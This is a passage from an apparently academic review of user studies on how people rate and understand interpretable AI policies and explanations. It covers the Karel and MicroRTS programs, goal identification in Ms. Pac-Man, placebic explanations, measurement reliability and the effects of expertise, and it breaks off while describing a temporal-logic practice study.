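Researchers often write that user studies have shown decision trees to be more interpretable than other models. Kohler and colleagues write that such studies "established the common beliefs" that these trees are more interpretable than weighted sums, neural networks and oblique trees, whose questions each combine several measurements. They cite four works by Freitas, Martens, Verbeke and their co-authors, and a fifth by Lavrač on the effect of a model's size. All five come from supervised learning, in which a program learns to classify or predict from examples with known answers, and none is about an agent's policy. Their subjects include protein function and data mining in medicine. The title of one identifies it as a position paper, and Lage and colleagues describe it as a review of work that equates interpretability with size.

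*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence about the forms themselves. Participants solved problems using decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules, and the researchers measured their accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome of each, did best on all three measures. Most participants also found them the easiest to use. The experiment therefore supports the view that form matters, but not that trees are the best form.

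The result may not hold for larger policies, because a full table doubles in size with each extra yes/no condition. The two conditions in the cart-pole tree need four columns, while ten conditions would need 1,024 columns unless some could be merged.

Lage and colleagues studied decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, rather than trees. They asked which kinds of complexity make decision sets harder to use. The rules described either the food preferences of aliens or the drugs that would treat their symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

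Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to choose a suitable food or drug. In verification, they checked whether a suggested food or drug was suitable. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether replacing one symptom or setting with another would change that answer. The researchers measured accuracy and the time taken for correct answers, and asked participants to rate the difficulty of each question before telling them whether they were right.

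The study recruited 900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk but analysed responses from only 367. Most of the others had not answered all three questions correctly in either of two practice rounds. The results therefore describe people who could handle simple logic, and the rules would probably be harder for the general public.

Among those who remained, each new concept in the rules, such as a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds to the response time. An extra rule added about one second, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same symptom in more rules had no clear effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out. Programmers routinely name conditions they use more than once, so a well-organised program might take longer to trace by hand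 than a repetitive one, but the study did not test this with programs.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made people respond to any difficulty by taking longer rather than making more mistakes. The type of task mattered more. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation, got more of them wrong, and rated them as harder.

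Difficulty ratings generally rose with response times, and Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes use ratings as a cheaper measure. But they warn that the relationship could be specific to Mechanical Turk, where people who finish sooner earn more per hour and may dislike slow questions for that reason.

Lage and colleagues summarize earlier work with conflicting results on model size. Some researchers had found longer models harder to simulate, while others had found that larger models could be more interpretable. The experiment by Huysmans and colleagues is similarly inconclusive about trees. Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which people described the boundaries of decision sets faster and more accurately than those of rule lists. The evidence from supervised learning supports testing different forms and sizes, but it does not give researchers a ranking they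 can apply to policies.

### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

Two recent studies asked people to trace a decision tree that represents a more complex policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) builds on SILVER, a method that turns a trained neural network into a simpler policy. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and showed them states from Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree. Over four trials, the participants worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants to test ReShap, a later method.

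Both papers attribute the prediction task to a protocol by Kohler and colleagues, but that protocol uses running time and memory to evaluate interpretability "without human evaluators". The cart-pole study by Silva and colleagues is a much closer precedent because its participants had to trace a policy by hand.

The trees in both studies branch on 16 features that a neural network extracts from the game screen. The features have numbers instead of names, and both papers acknowledge that they have no clear meaning. In the earlier paper's tree, one path to action 7 requires feature 12 to be at most 14,173, feature 4 to be at most 2,305 and feature 2 to be at most 6,695. Anyone who can compare numbers can follow this path. The task measures simulatability in its narrowest sense, because participants could answer every question correctly without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet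 or fleeing a ghost.

Both papers give little detail to support their conclusion that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". Qian and Zhao do not mention the participants' accuracy, times or trust ratings when they discuss their results. Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and ratings but give no averages or statistical tests in the text. Each study tested only one tree and did not compare it with another form of policy or with a group given no policy, so even high accuracy could not show that trees are easier to follow than the alternatives.

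Both papers describe a second task, in which people watch paired clips of the original agent and its simplified version and rate how much they trust each. The task would have tested understanding if it had asked people which clip came from the printed tree.

The four questions in the *ReShap* study also don't match the tree that *ReShap* says they are based on. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but that tree first tests feature 13, so nobody could use it to answer them. The questions do fit the tree in the earlier paper. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188, which leads to action 7 on the path above. The questions probably come from the earlier study. If so, the 50 participants' answers are evidence about the old tree, and nobody has yet been tested on the tree that ReShap produced.

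## Do ratings agree with what people can do?

In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis asked people to rate policies and then tested whether they had understood them. The policies were short programs of a kind that other researchers had called interpretable without testing the claim. People were best at recognising the programs they rated highest, but the harder programs ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

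### Rating a program and recognising what it does

Thirty-three people judged five programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. The shortest program, StairClimber, repeats four commands (turn left, move, turn right, move) until Karel reaches a marker. Anyone who traces them can see Karel climbing a staircase. The other programs are longer and combine loops with conditions.

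People rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5. They then watched several videos and picked the one that matched the program.

| Karel program | Lines | Average rating | Picked the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |
| FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

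ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

TopOff ranks third by rating and fifth by accuracy, and Seeder is the reverse. The other three programs have the same rank on both measures. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

A correlation of 0.6 across only five programs is weak evidence that ratings agree with accuracy. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of these would give a correlation of at least 0.6, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high 17.5% of the time. With five programs, a correlation is significant at the usual two-sided 0.05 level only if the two orders are identical or exactly opposite. The result also depends heavily on the easy programs. Without StairClimber, the correlation falls to 0.2, and among the three hardest programs the order by accuracy is the reverse of the order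 by rating.

People were twice as good at recognising Seeder as TopOff, but rated the two programs about equally hard to interpret. The difference was statistically significant for accuracy but not for ratings.

Bashir and colleagues think the videos may be responsible. A few participants said they could easily rule out some videos for Seeder, so they might have found the right one without fully understanding the program. This could explain Seeder's high accuracy, but not why people gave TopOff a middling rating and then mostly picked the wrong video. TopOff's wrong videos may have been unusually convincing, or people may have misread the program without noticing. Bashir and colleagues don't say how many videos people chose from, so we cannot correct the scores for guessing. If there were four, TopOff's 31% would be little better than chance. Showing the same videos to people who had not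 read the programs would have revealed how many they could pick correctly by elimination.

### Padding a program with useless code

Another 60 people judged programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build and fight. Bashir and colleagues made longer copies of two programs by adding code that never affects the game. One added line, for example, orders workers to train soldiers, which workers cannot do.

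| MicroRTS program | Lines | Average rating | Picked the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 11 | 3.90 | 56% |
| Program 1, padded | 23 | 3.40 | 49% |
| Program 2 | 11 | 3.90 | 59% |
| Program 2, padded | 23 | 3.19 | 40% |

This comparison is better controlled than the one between the Karel programs, because padding changes how a program looks without changing what it does. Padding lowered both ratings significantly. Accuracy also fell, by 6 and 19 percentage points, but neither fall was statistically significant.

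The padding may have confused people as well as annoyed them. Accuracy fell along with the ratings, and 19 points is a large drop. The test may have been too crude to detect a real loss of understanding, because people answered only one video question per program, and each answer was either right or wrong. A five-point rating can show smaller changes in opinion.

### A computed score that followed the ratings

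Bashir and colleagues ran these studies to check LINT, a score that needs no human participants. LINT measures how well a program can be reconstructed from a plain-English description. One language model describes what the program does, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. A second model writes a new program using only this description and the rules of the programming language. A third checks that the description avoids jargon and line-by-line instructions. The score can be the share of states in which the new program chooses the same action as the original.

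StairClimber had a LINT score of 0.93, Maze 0.63 and the other three Karel programs less than 0.05. Across individual answers, LINT had a correlation of 0.447 with ratings but only 0.204 with picking the right video. Bashir and colleagues again point to Seeder, which people recognised almost as often as Maze. Its LINT score was far lower than Maze's, which is closer to the low ratings people gave it. An easy video may have helped people recognise Seeder, but it could not have raised the program's LINT score.

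The gap also has a statistical cause. LINT gives each program a single score, so it cannot predict differences between people who read the same program, and those differences make up most of the variation in the video answers. Even a score that matched each program's accuracy perfectly would have correlated with the individual answers at only about 0.31. For ratings, the study's confidence intervals suggest a maximum of roughly 0.55. LINT therefore reached about two-thirds of the possible correlation with accuracy and four-fifths of the possible correlation with ratings. It followed ratings more closely than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw correlations suggest.

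Bashir and colleagues also asked GPT-4, the model they used throughout, to rate each program's interpretability directly. These ratings had a correlation of 0.02 with people's ratings for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS. How well the model could work with a program predicted people's ratings much better than the model's own ratings did.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) warned in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, an earlier paper on LINT, that a model may have more or less knowledge than a program's intended readers, and they still regarded user studies as the "gold standard". For example, a newer model might be able to rebuild FourCorners from a description, which would raise the program's LINT score without making the program any clearer to people.

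### Recognising an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of goal test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose its goal from the four options. They answered four questions for each type of explanation and said how confident they were in each answer. Afterwards, they rated each type from 1 to 5.

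| Explanation | Correct (guessing: 25%) | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of the parts of the screen that mattered | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People said they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals from the sentence. The reward forecast came second for accuracy and last in both ratings. Still, people who said they did not understand the forecasts were often right. About half the time, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other three goals.

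How well confidence matched accuracy also depended on the explanation. With the video, people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident, 49% when neutral, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident. They were right 80% of the time when very unconfident, but that figure comes from only five answers. With the sentence, they were right about 29% of the time whether they felt unconfident, neutral or confident, and 21% when very confident. They felt confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the sentence, but only about 28% of those 220 were correct.

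Towers and colleagues report that self-reported ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy for any of the explanations. They chart the ratings against the scores but don't give correlation coefficients. Each score comes from only four questions, which they acknowledge is very few. With the heatmap, most people were probably guessing, so their scores differed mainly by luck, which ratings can't predict. The heatmap ratings were also poorly calibrated, because people who did no better than chance still rated their understanding at 3.23 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

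### Explanations that add nothing

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no useful information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether such explanations can be detected from people's ratings. Their 189 participants advised imaginary Americans on when to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Starting later means higher monthly payments but fewer years of them.

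Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group received no explanation. Another received placebic explanations, such as the statement that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run" for someone whose best age was 70. The third received useful ones, such as the advice that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without explanations.

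In this test, the average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. Errors were significantly lower with useful explanations than with placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The study could not establish whether the groups differed in how much the explanations had helped them understand.

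Among individuals, some of the ratings did follow performance:

| Rating (average of three statements) | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | −0.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | −0.07 |
| How much the explanations helped | −0.32 |

The negative signs mean that people who made smaller errors gave higher ratings. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus payment after every answer. One statement they rated was that the practice section "prepared me well for the test section". Someone who had just seen that they did badly had good reason to disagree. The correlation of −0.39 may therefore show only that people remember how a test went. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings depended more on how well people did than on the quality of the explanations they had read.

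### Earlier studies

Researchers had found similar mismatches for simpler AI systems. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to rate how well an explanation showed why a program had made its decision, and then to predict its decision on an altered case. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For a program that classified film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range includes zero, but a change near its upper end would be large enough to make ratings useful. At 5 points per step, people who gave a 7 would be about 30 points more accurate than those who gave a 1. Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown that there is no link.

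*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some people read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol rather than 4. Others read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only the result. People predicted the app's decisions with 64% accuracy after counterfactual explanations, 61% after causal ones and 59% with neither. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but people were much more satisfied with the counterfactual ones (27.8 against 22.8 out of 40). The control group's satisfaction was 25.9, which was higher than the causal group's, but not significantly.

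*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that tested "white-box" explanations, which show a program's inner workings. These explanations improved people's measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood. Researchers who relied only on ratings would have missed the improvement.

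Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, according to Shymanski and colleagues, that neither people's opinions nor tests of their understanding are good predictors of how well a person and an AI system perform together. A prediction test is therefore not enough if the aim is better decisions.

### Why people overestimate their understanding

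One likely cause is the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Explanations of single decisions may encourage the same mistake about policies. Someone who reads that the cart moved right because the pole was leaning right may feel that they understand the policy, and then be surprised when the cart moves left because the pole is already swinging back.

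The best evidence comes from an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which Rong and colleagues summarise. When people had to apply their understanding of an AI system, their ratings of that understanding consistently fell. Shymanski and colleagues add that the illusion of understanding especially affected people without expertise in the subject. But in *HIVE*, ratings fell only after people saw their scores, not after the task itself. The type of task may matter, because having to work something out can reveal a gap in a person's knowledge, whereas someone picking from a list can always choose an answer without noticing a gap.

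Another possible cause is fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People may think they understand a policy because its explanation is easy to take in. This would explain why people rated the next-action sentence in Ms. Pac-Man so highly, since anyone can understand a sentence about what the agent will do next without learning anything about its goal. It would also explain why placebic advice was as satisfying as useful advice, and why Schuff and colleagues found that people felt better able to predict a program when the same numbers appeared as a heatmap.

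The evidence for fluency is much weaker than that for the illusion, because none of these studies measured ease of reading separately from understanding. The padded MicroRTS programs come closest to a test, but padding also adds real work, because readers have to figure out that the extra code does nothing. In a better experiment, people would rate the same decision tree and predict its actions in both a clean layout and a cramped one. If the cramped layout lowered ratings but not accuracy, fluency would be the likely reason.

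### Agreement across policies and across people

"Do ratings agree with performance?" can mean two different things. It can mean that the policies with higher average ratings are the ones people do better on. It can also mean that, among people who read the same policy, those who give it higher ratings do better. Either can be true without the other, as in this invented example with ratings out of 5 and scores out of 10:

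| Person | Rating of tree | Score on tree | Rating of network | Score on network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The tree has both the higher average rating and the higher average score, so comparing average ratings correctly identifies the better form. But within each form, the person with the highest rating has the lowest score, and the correlation between ratings and scores is −1. Pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of 0.38, which describes neither the agreement between the averages nor the disagreement within each form.

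Showing that ratings agree with performance across policies doesn't show that they agree across people, or the reverse. A researcher who wants to know whether trees are easier to understand than networks needs agreement across policies, while a hospital that wants to know which of its doctors have understood a treatment policy needs agreement across people.

The Karel correlation of 0.6 is across policies. Bashir and colleagues also had a rating and a video answer from each person for each program, but they do not report whether the people who rated TopOff highly were the ones who recognised it. In the pension study, people were equally satisfied with useful and placebic explanations, so ratings did not distinguish between the two kinds. The correlations with test error in that study are mostly across people. The two groups given explanations differed too little in their ratings to account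 for much of the −0.32 correlation. Silva and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 between ratings and correct answers is also mainly across people, although it mixes several forms of explanation.

There is more evidence on whether ratings agree with performance across people than across policies, because one experiment can easily include 100 participants but rarely includes more than a handful of policies. Testing agreement across policies properly would take perhaps 30 policies, with each person rating and answering questions about a few of them.

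### How unreliable measures hide agreement

A low correlation can also mean that the measures are poor. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation toward zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

If the true correlation between felt and actual understanding is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. With only 33 participants, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.58, so a researcher would probably report that ratings and performance were unrelated.

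Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to estimate how much this matters. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly determined the class. Its overlap with the correct stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which group a person was in. After 20 practice trials with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines without feedback, and then rated the explanations.

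Across all groups, the five rating items correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlations with accuracy were at most 0.24. Among participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct.

Part of this pattern could come from attenuation. The Kuder–Richardson formula 21 estimates a test's reliability from its number of questions k, the average number of correct answers M and the variance of the scores s²:

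reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) / (k × s²))

Applied to the averages and standard deviations that Baer and colleagues report, it gives:

| Overlap of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 23.7 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 63% | 17.9 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 54% | 13.1 | 0.29 |
| 55% | 53% | 12.5 | 0.21 |

The formula treats all questions as equally hard, so these are rough estimates, but the trend is clear. In the 70% and 55% groups, nearly everyone was close to guessing, so their scores contain little information about who understood more. If the ratings were equally reliable in every group, a correlation of 0.43 in the 100% group would shrink to about 0.21 in the 55% group with no change in the underlying relationship.

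Most of the ratings in the 85% group had almost no correlation with accuracy. Attenuation does not explain this, because the group's test was still fairly reliable and we would expect a correlation of about 0.38. Ratings therefore seem to have been a worse guide in that group, possibly because a slightly misplaced heatmap looks as convincing as a correct one.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but they need good estimates of both reliabilities. If they just assume the reliabilities are low enough, they can turn almost any weak correlation into a strong one. A longer test is a better solution, because one video question per program, or four questions per explanation, is too few to judge whether an individual understands a policy.

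### The case for keeping ratings

Even with these problems, ratings have some advantages. Bashir and colleagues point out that asking people how interpretable a program is directly addresses what the researchers want to measure, although people's impressions may be wrong. Ratings can also reflect effort, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two doctors may both predict a policy's decisions perfectly, but if one is given a form of the policy that takes a few seconds to use and the other a form that takes ten minutes of arithmetic, their ratings will probably differ.

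Gyevnar and Towers argue that people's opinions of a policy also affect whether they use it. A hospital gains little from a treatment policy that doctors could understand with effort but ignore because they find it confusing. A low rating is therefore useful information about adoption, even if it reflects a dislike of the layout.

The tests also have faults. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people given the next-action sentence identified the survival goal 47% of the time, but much of that accuracy came from favouring that answer. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, and about two-thirds of those answers were about agents with other goals. The pension test measured how much people had learned about pensions, so someone could have done well without understanding the agent.

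Correct predictions don't always show understanding either. Among the people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. When Baer and colleagues asked them what pattern the AI used, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to describe it, while others may have learned to read the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing.

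Rong and colleagues recommend collecting both self-reports and observed behaviour. The two are most useful when researchers compare them for each person. Among people who pick the wrong video, someone who rates TopOff 2 out of 5 knows they need help and would probably check with a colleague before relying on the program, while someone who rates it 5 would probably rely on it without checking. Average ratings and average accuracy cannot show how many people are in each group.

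## How does expertise change the ratings?

How much weight a rating deserves may depend on who gives it. If someone rates the TopOff program 5 out of 5 for interpretability, it matters whether that person has been writing programs for ten years or has just finished a tutorial. There are several kinds of expertise, and a person who has one may lack the others, which complicates researchers' common assumption that experts' ratings deserve more weight.

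### Three kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which a policy acts. A neurologist who reads the dementia policies can notice that one of them orders a pointless scan. Technical expertise is knowledge of programming, machine learning or formal logic, and it helps a person work out what a program or formula does. Practice with a notation is narrower, and means having used that notation to answer the kind of question in the study. The physicians who compared a decision tree to a flow chart had gained practice with trees without needing technical expertise.

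Specialists in formal notations often work with them at a higher level and may not have practice in checking a formula by hand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) make this point in *STL*, where they asked people to check rules written in temporal logic for a team of robots. Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must happen and when. They also summarise older studies of Z, a notation for specifying software, in which years of experience predicted correct readings better than the type of training did. Students in one class on Z answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly but only 63% of those about incomplete operations.

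Studies record expertise by job, self-rating or test. Both surveys of doctors used respondents' jobs, which are easy to check but reveal little about their experience with belief triangles. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people interpret the question differently. Some of Siu and colleagues' participants thought that everyday arithmetic counted as knowledge of formal logic, and others thought that speaking several languages made them familiar with linguistics. The researchers read participants' written explanations and lowered some of the ratings, but never raised any. This approach keeps beginners out of the expert group but can leave experts who underrated themselves among the novices.

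*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) also used self-ratings, in this case of computer science experience. Its authors hope to add a short quiz in future work. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) instead tested participants by timing them as they built a house alone in the video game Minecraft, before giving them an AI partner.

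### How experts and novices could differ

Experts could rate every form higher or lower than novices do, rank the forms differently, or give ratings that correlate more or less strongly with their own performance. This table illustrates each possibility with invented numbers. Ratings are averages out of 5, and the last column is the correlation between people's ratings and their scores on a prediction test.

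| Raters | Tree | Program | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Experts who are stricter | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Experts who rank the forms differently | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Experts who are better calibrated | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The strict experts rate both forms half a point lower than the novices do, so both groups would choose the same form. The experts who rank the forms differently would choose the other form. The better-calibrated experts give the same average ratings as the novices, but their individual ratings indicate much more reliably who has misread the policy.

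A standard statistical model can test for differences in strictness and ranking:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × program + b₂ × expert + b₃ × program × expert + person + policy + error

The variable "program" is 1 for a program and 0 for a tree, and "expert" is 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice. In the table, b₀ is 4.0, the novices' rating of the tree, and b₁ is −1.5, the difference when they rate the program instead. For the strict experts, b₂ is −0.5 and b₃ is 0. For the experts who prefer programs, b₂ is −1.0 and b₃ is 2.5, so their rating of the program is 4.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 2.5 = 4.0. A researcher who claims that experts and novices prefer different forms has to show that b₃, which statisticians call the interaction, isn't zero.

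The "person" term allows for people who rate everything highly, and the "policy" term allows for policies that are hard to follow in any form. To test for calibration, the researcher adds each person's test score and the product of that score and "expert" to the model. A positive coefficient on the product means that experts' ratings rise more steeply with their scores than novices' ratings do.

A survey of experts alone cannot estimate the interaction. When "expert" is 1 for everyone, the model shrinks to this:

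rating = (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃) × program + person + policy + error

We can then estimate only the two sums from the data. The five physicians in the POETREE survey may have preferred the tree because nearly everyone finds trees easier, or because doctors in particular do. Surveying 500 physicians instead of five would not settle which explanation is right.

Adding a few novices is not enough either. Suppose N people each rate both forms, and the difference between a person's two ratings has standard deviation s. The average preference then has standard error s/√N. The interaction is the difference between the experts' average preference and the novices'. With N/2 people in each group, its standard error is 2s/√N. A study therefore needs four times as many people to measure the difference between the groups as precisely as the overall preference. It needs even more if experts are in the minority,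 as they usually are.

### Programmers and a self-driving car

Ehsan and Riedl (2020, *Human-centered Explainable AI*) noticed in a case study that people with technical knowledge of computing perceived explanations differently from people without it, especially in how confident they felt and how understandable they found the explanations. This evidence was qualitative and only suggestive. They suggested following it up by giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and ordinary passengers of self-driving cars.

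Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment comes close to this. They recruited 231 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 46 of whom reported some computer science experience. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person saw it in one of four forms: a decision tree with three levels of questions, a paragraph of text generated from the tree, an indented version of the text with simpler wording, or a program made of if-else statements. All four described the same behaviour, so, unlike in the doctors' surveys, differences in behaviour could not explain a preference.

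People watched four short clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with the explanation in front of them and rated the explanation.

| Measure | All participants | With more computer science experience |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | Tree and program better than tidier text | Tidier text loses ground to tree and program |
| Usefulness | Tidier text better than tree and program | Both texts lose ground to program |
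| Ease of use | Tree and both texts better than program | Texts lose ground to program |

People who had the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who had the tidier text, but they rated the tree as less useful. Tambwekar and Gombolay summarise this as a preference for text over trees. The usefulness ratings support this, but the paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text.

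The last column describes interactions. People with more computer science experience gave programs relatively better ratings, as we would expect if they were used to reading them. Comments from people with little programming experience are consistent with this. Many found the program confusing, and one called it "functionally useless". Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to their ratings or predictions.

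The evidence for these interactions is weaker than the p-values suggest, even though some p-values are below 0.01. If the 46 experienced people were spread evenly over the four forms, only about 12 of them saw each one. A simple comparison of people with and without experience would then reliably detect only an interaction of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Significant estimates from groups this small also tend to exaggerate the true effect. The researchers chose which terms to keep in each model by how well those terms fitted the data, then tested them on the same data, which makes p-values too small.

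The paper is also inconsistent about experience. Its table of significant factors covers nine measures and lists education for three of the ratings, but it does not list computer science experience for any measure. The table may leave out interactions. The model also could not include the "person" and "policy" terms, because each person saw only one form and the study used only one policy.

Another problem with the interaction for prediction scores is that the score depends on confidence. Each correct answer adds the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracts it. The final score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Suppose someone gets three of the four questions right both times, but their confidence rises from 0.6 to 1. Their total rises from 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 1.2 to 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, so they gain 0.8 points without predicting the car any better.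 Programmers may have gained from the program partly because it made them more confident. The number of correct answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't report how experience affected it.

Two earlier papers, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) and *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), report the same estimates from 231 people, so the three papers count as one study. The 2021 paper concludes that experience increases people's preference for both trees and programs. The ratings don't support the claim about trees, because the only reported interaction involving the tree is in the prediction scores.

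### Checking rules in temporal logic

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can use temporal logic to check what an agent will do. In the version they used, signal temporal logic, F[0,20](at the flag) means "at the flag at some point in steps 0 to 20", and G[0,20](away from red) means "away from the red players throughout steps 0 to 20". Such a rule limits behaviour but does not choose actions, so it is not a policy. Researchers often claim that people can read these rules to check that a robot will behave safely. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

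The 62 participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game with rules for the blue team and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed the blue team to lose. Losing plans can be easy to miss. For example, a robot that reaches the flag at step 12 and stays there satisfies both of the rules above but never brings the flag home.

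On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. People usually recognised valid rules but missed most cases where the blue team could lose, perhaps because they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

People more familiar with formal methods, which include temporal logic, were slightly more accurate. The correlation between familiarity and accuracy was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the differences in people's rankings. The 13 people who rated their familiarity at least 4 out of 5 did not differ significantly from the other 49 in how often they gave each answer, so there is no clear sign that training protected them from the bias toward "valid".

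The two groups seemed to differ in confidence. The unfamiliar group was slightly more confident when right than when wrong. The familiar group was very confident whether right or wrong, with no significant difference. Siu and colleagues conclude that the experts were overconfident, and the experts' high confidence in wrong answers supports this.

The claim that the experts could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones is less certain. We can work out from the novices' p-value that their mean confidence gap was about 0.47 times the standard deviation of that gap across people. If the experts had a gap of the same relative size, a test on 13 people would detect it only about a third of the time. The experts may therefore have been as well calibrated as the novices in this respect, but too few for the study to show it.

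Participants also rated the three formats used to present the rules: raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The text version translated every symbol, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only reason people did badly. The paper reports these preferences only for all participants combined, so it is unclear whether those who knew formal methods liked the formulas better.

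### Giving people practice

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be doctors or programmers, so experts and novices always differ in other ways too. Siu and colleagues recruited experts by emailing research groups and found most of the other participants through a volunteer pool. Participants' level of education also predicted their accuracy. Researchers can, however, randomly assign who gets practice.

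In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to each judge ten sets of rules for a similar game as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two first had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". One of these two groups also received feedback on whether its paths obeyed the rules.

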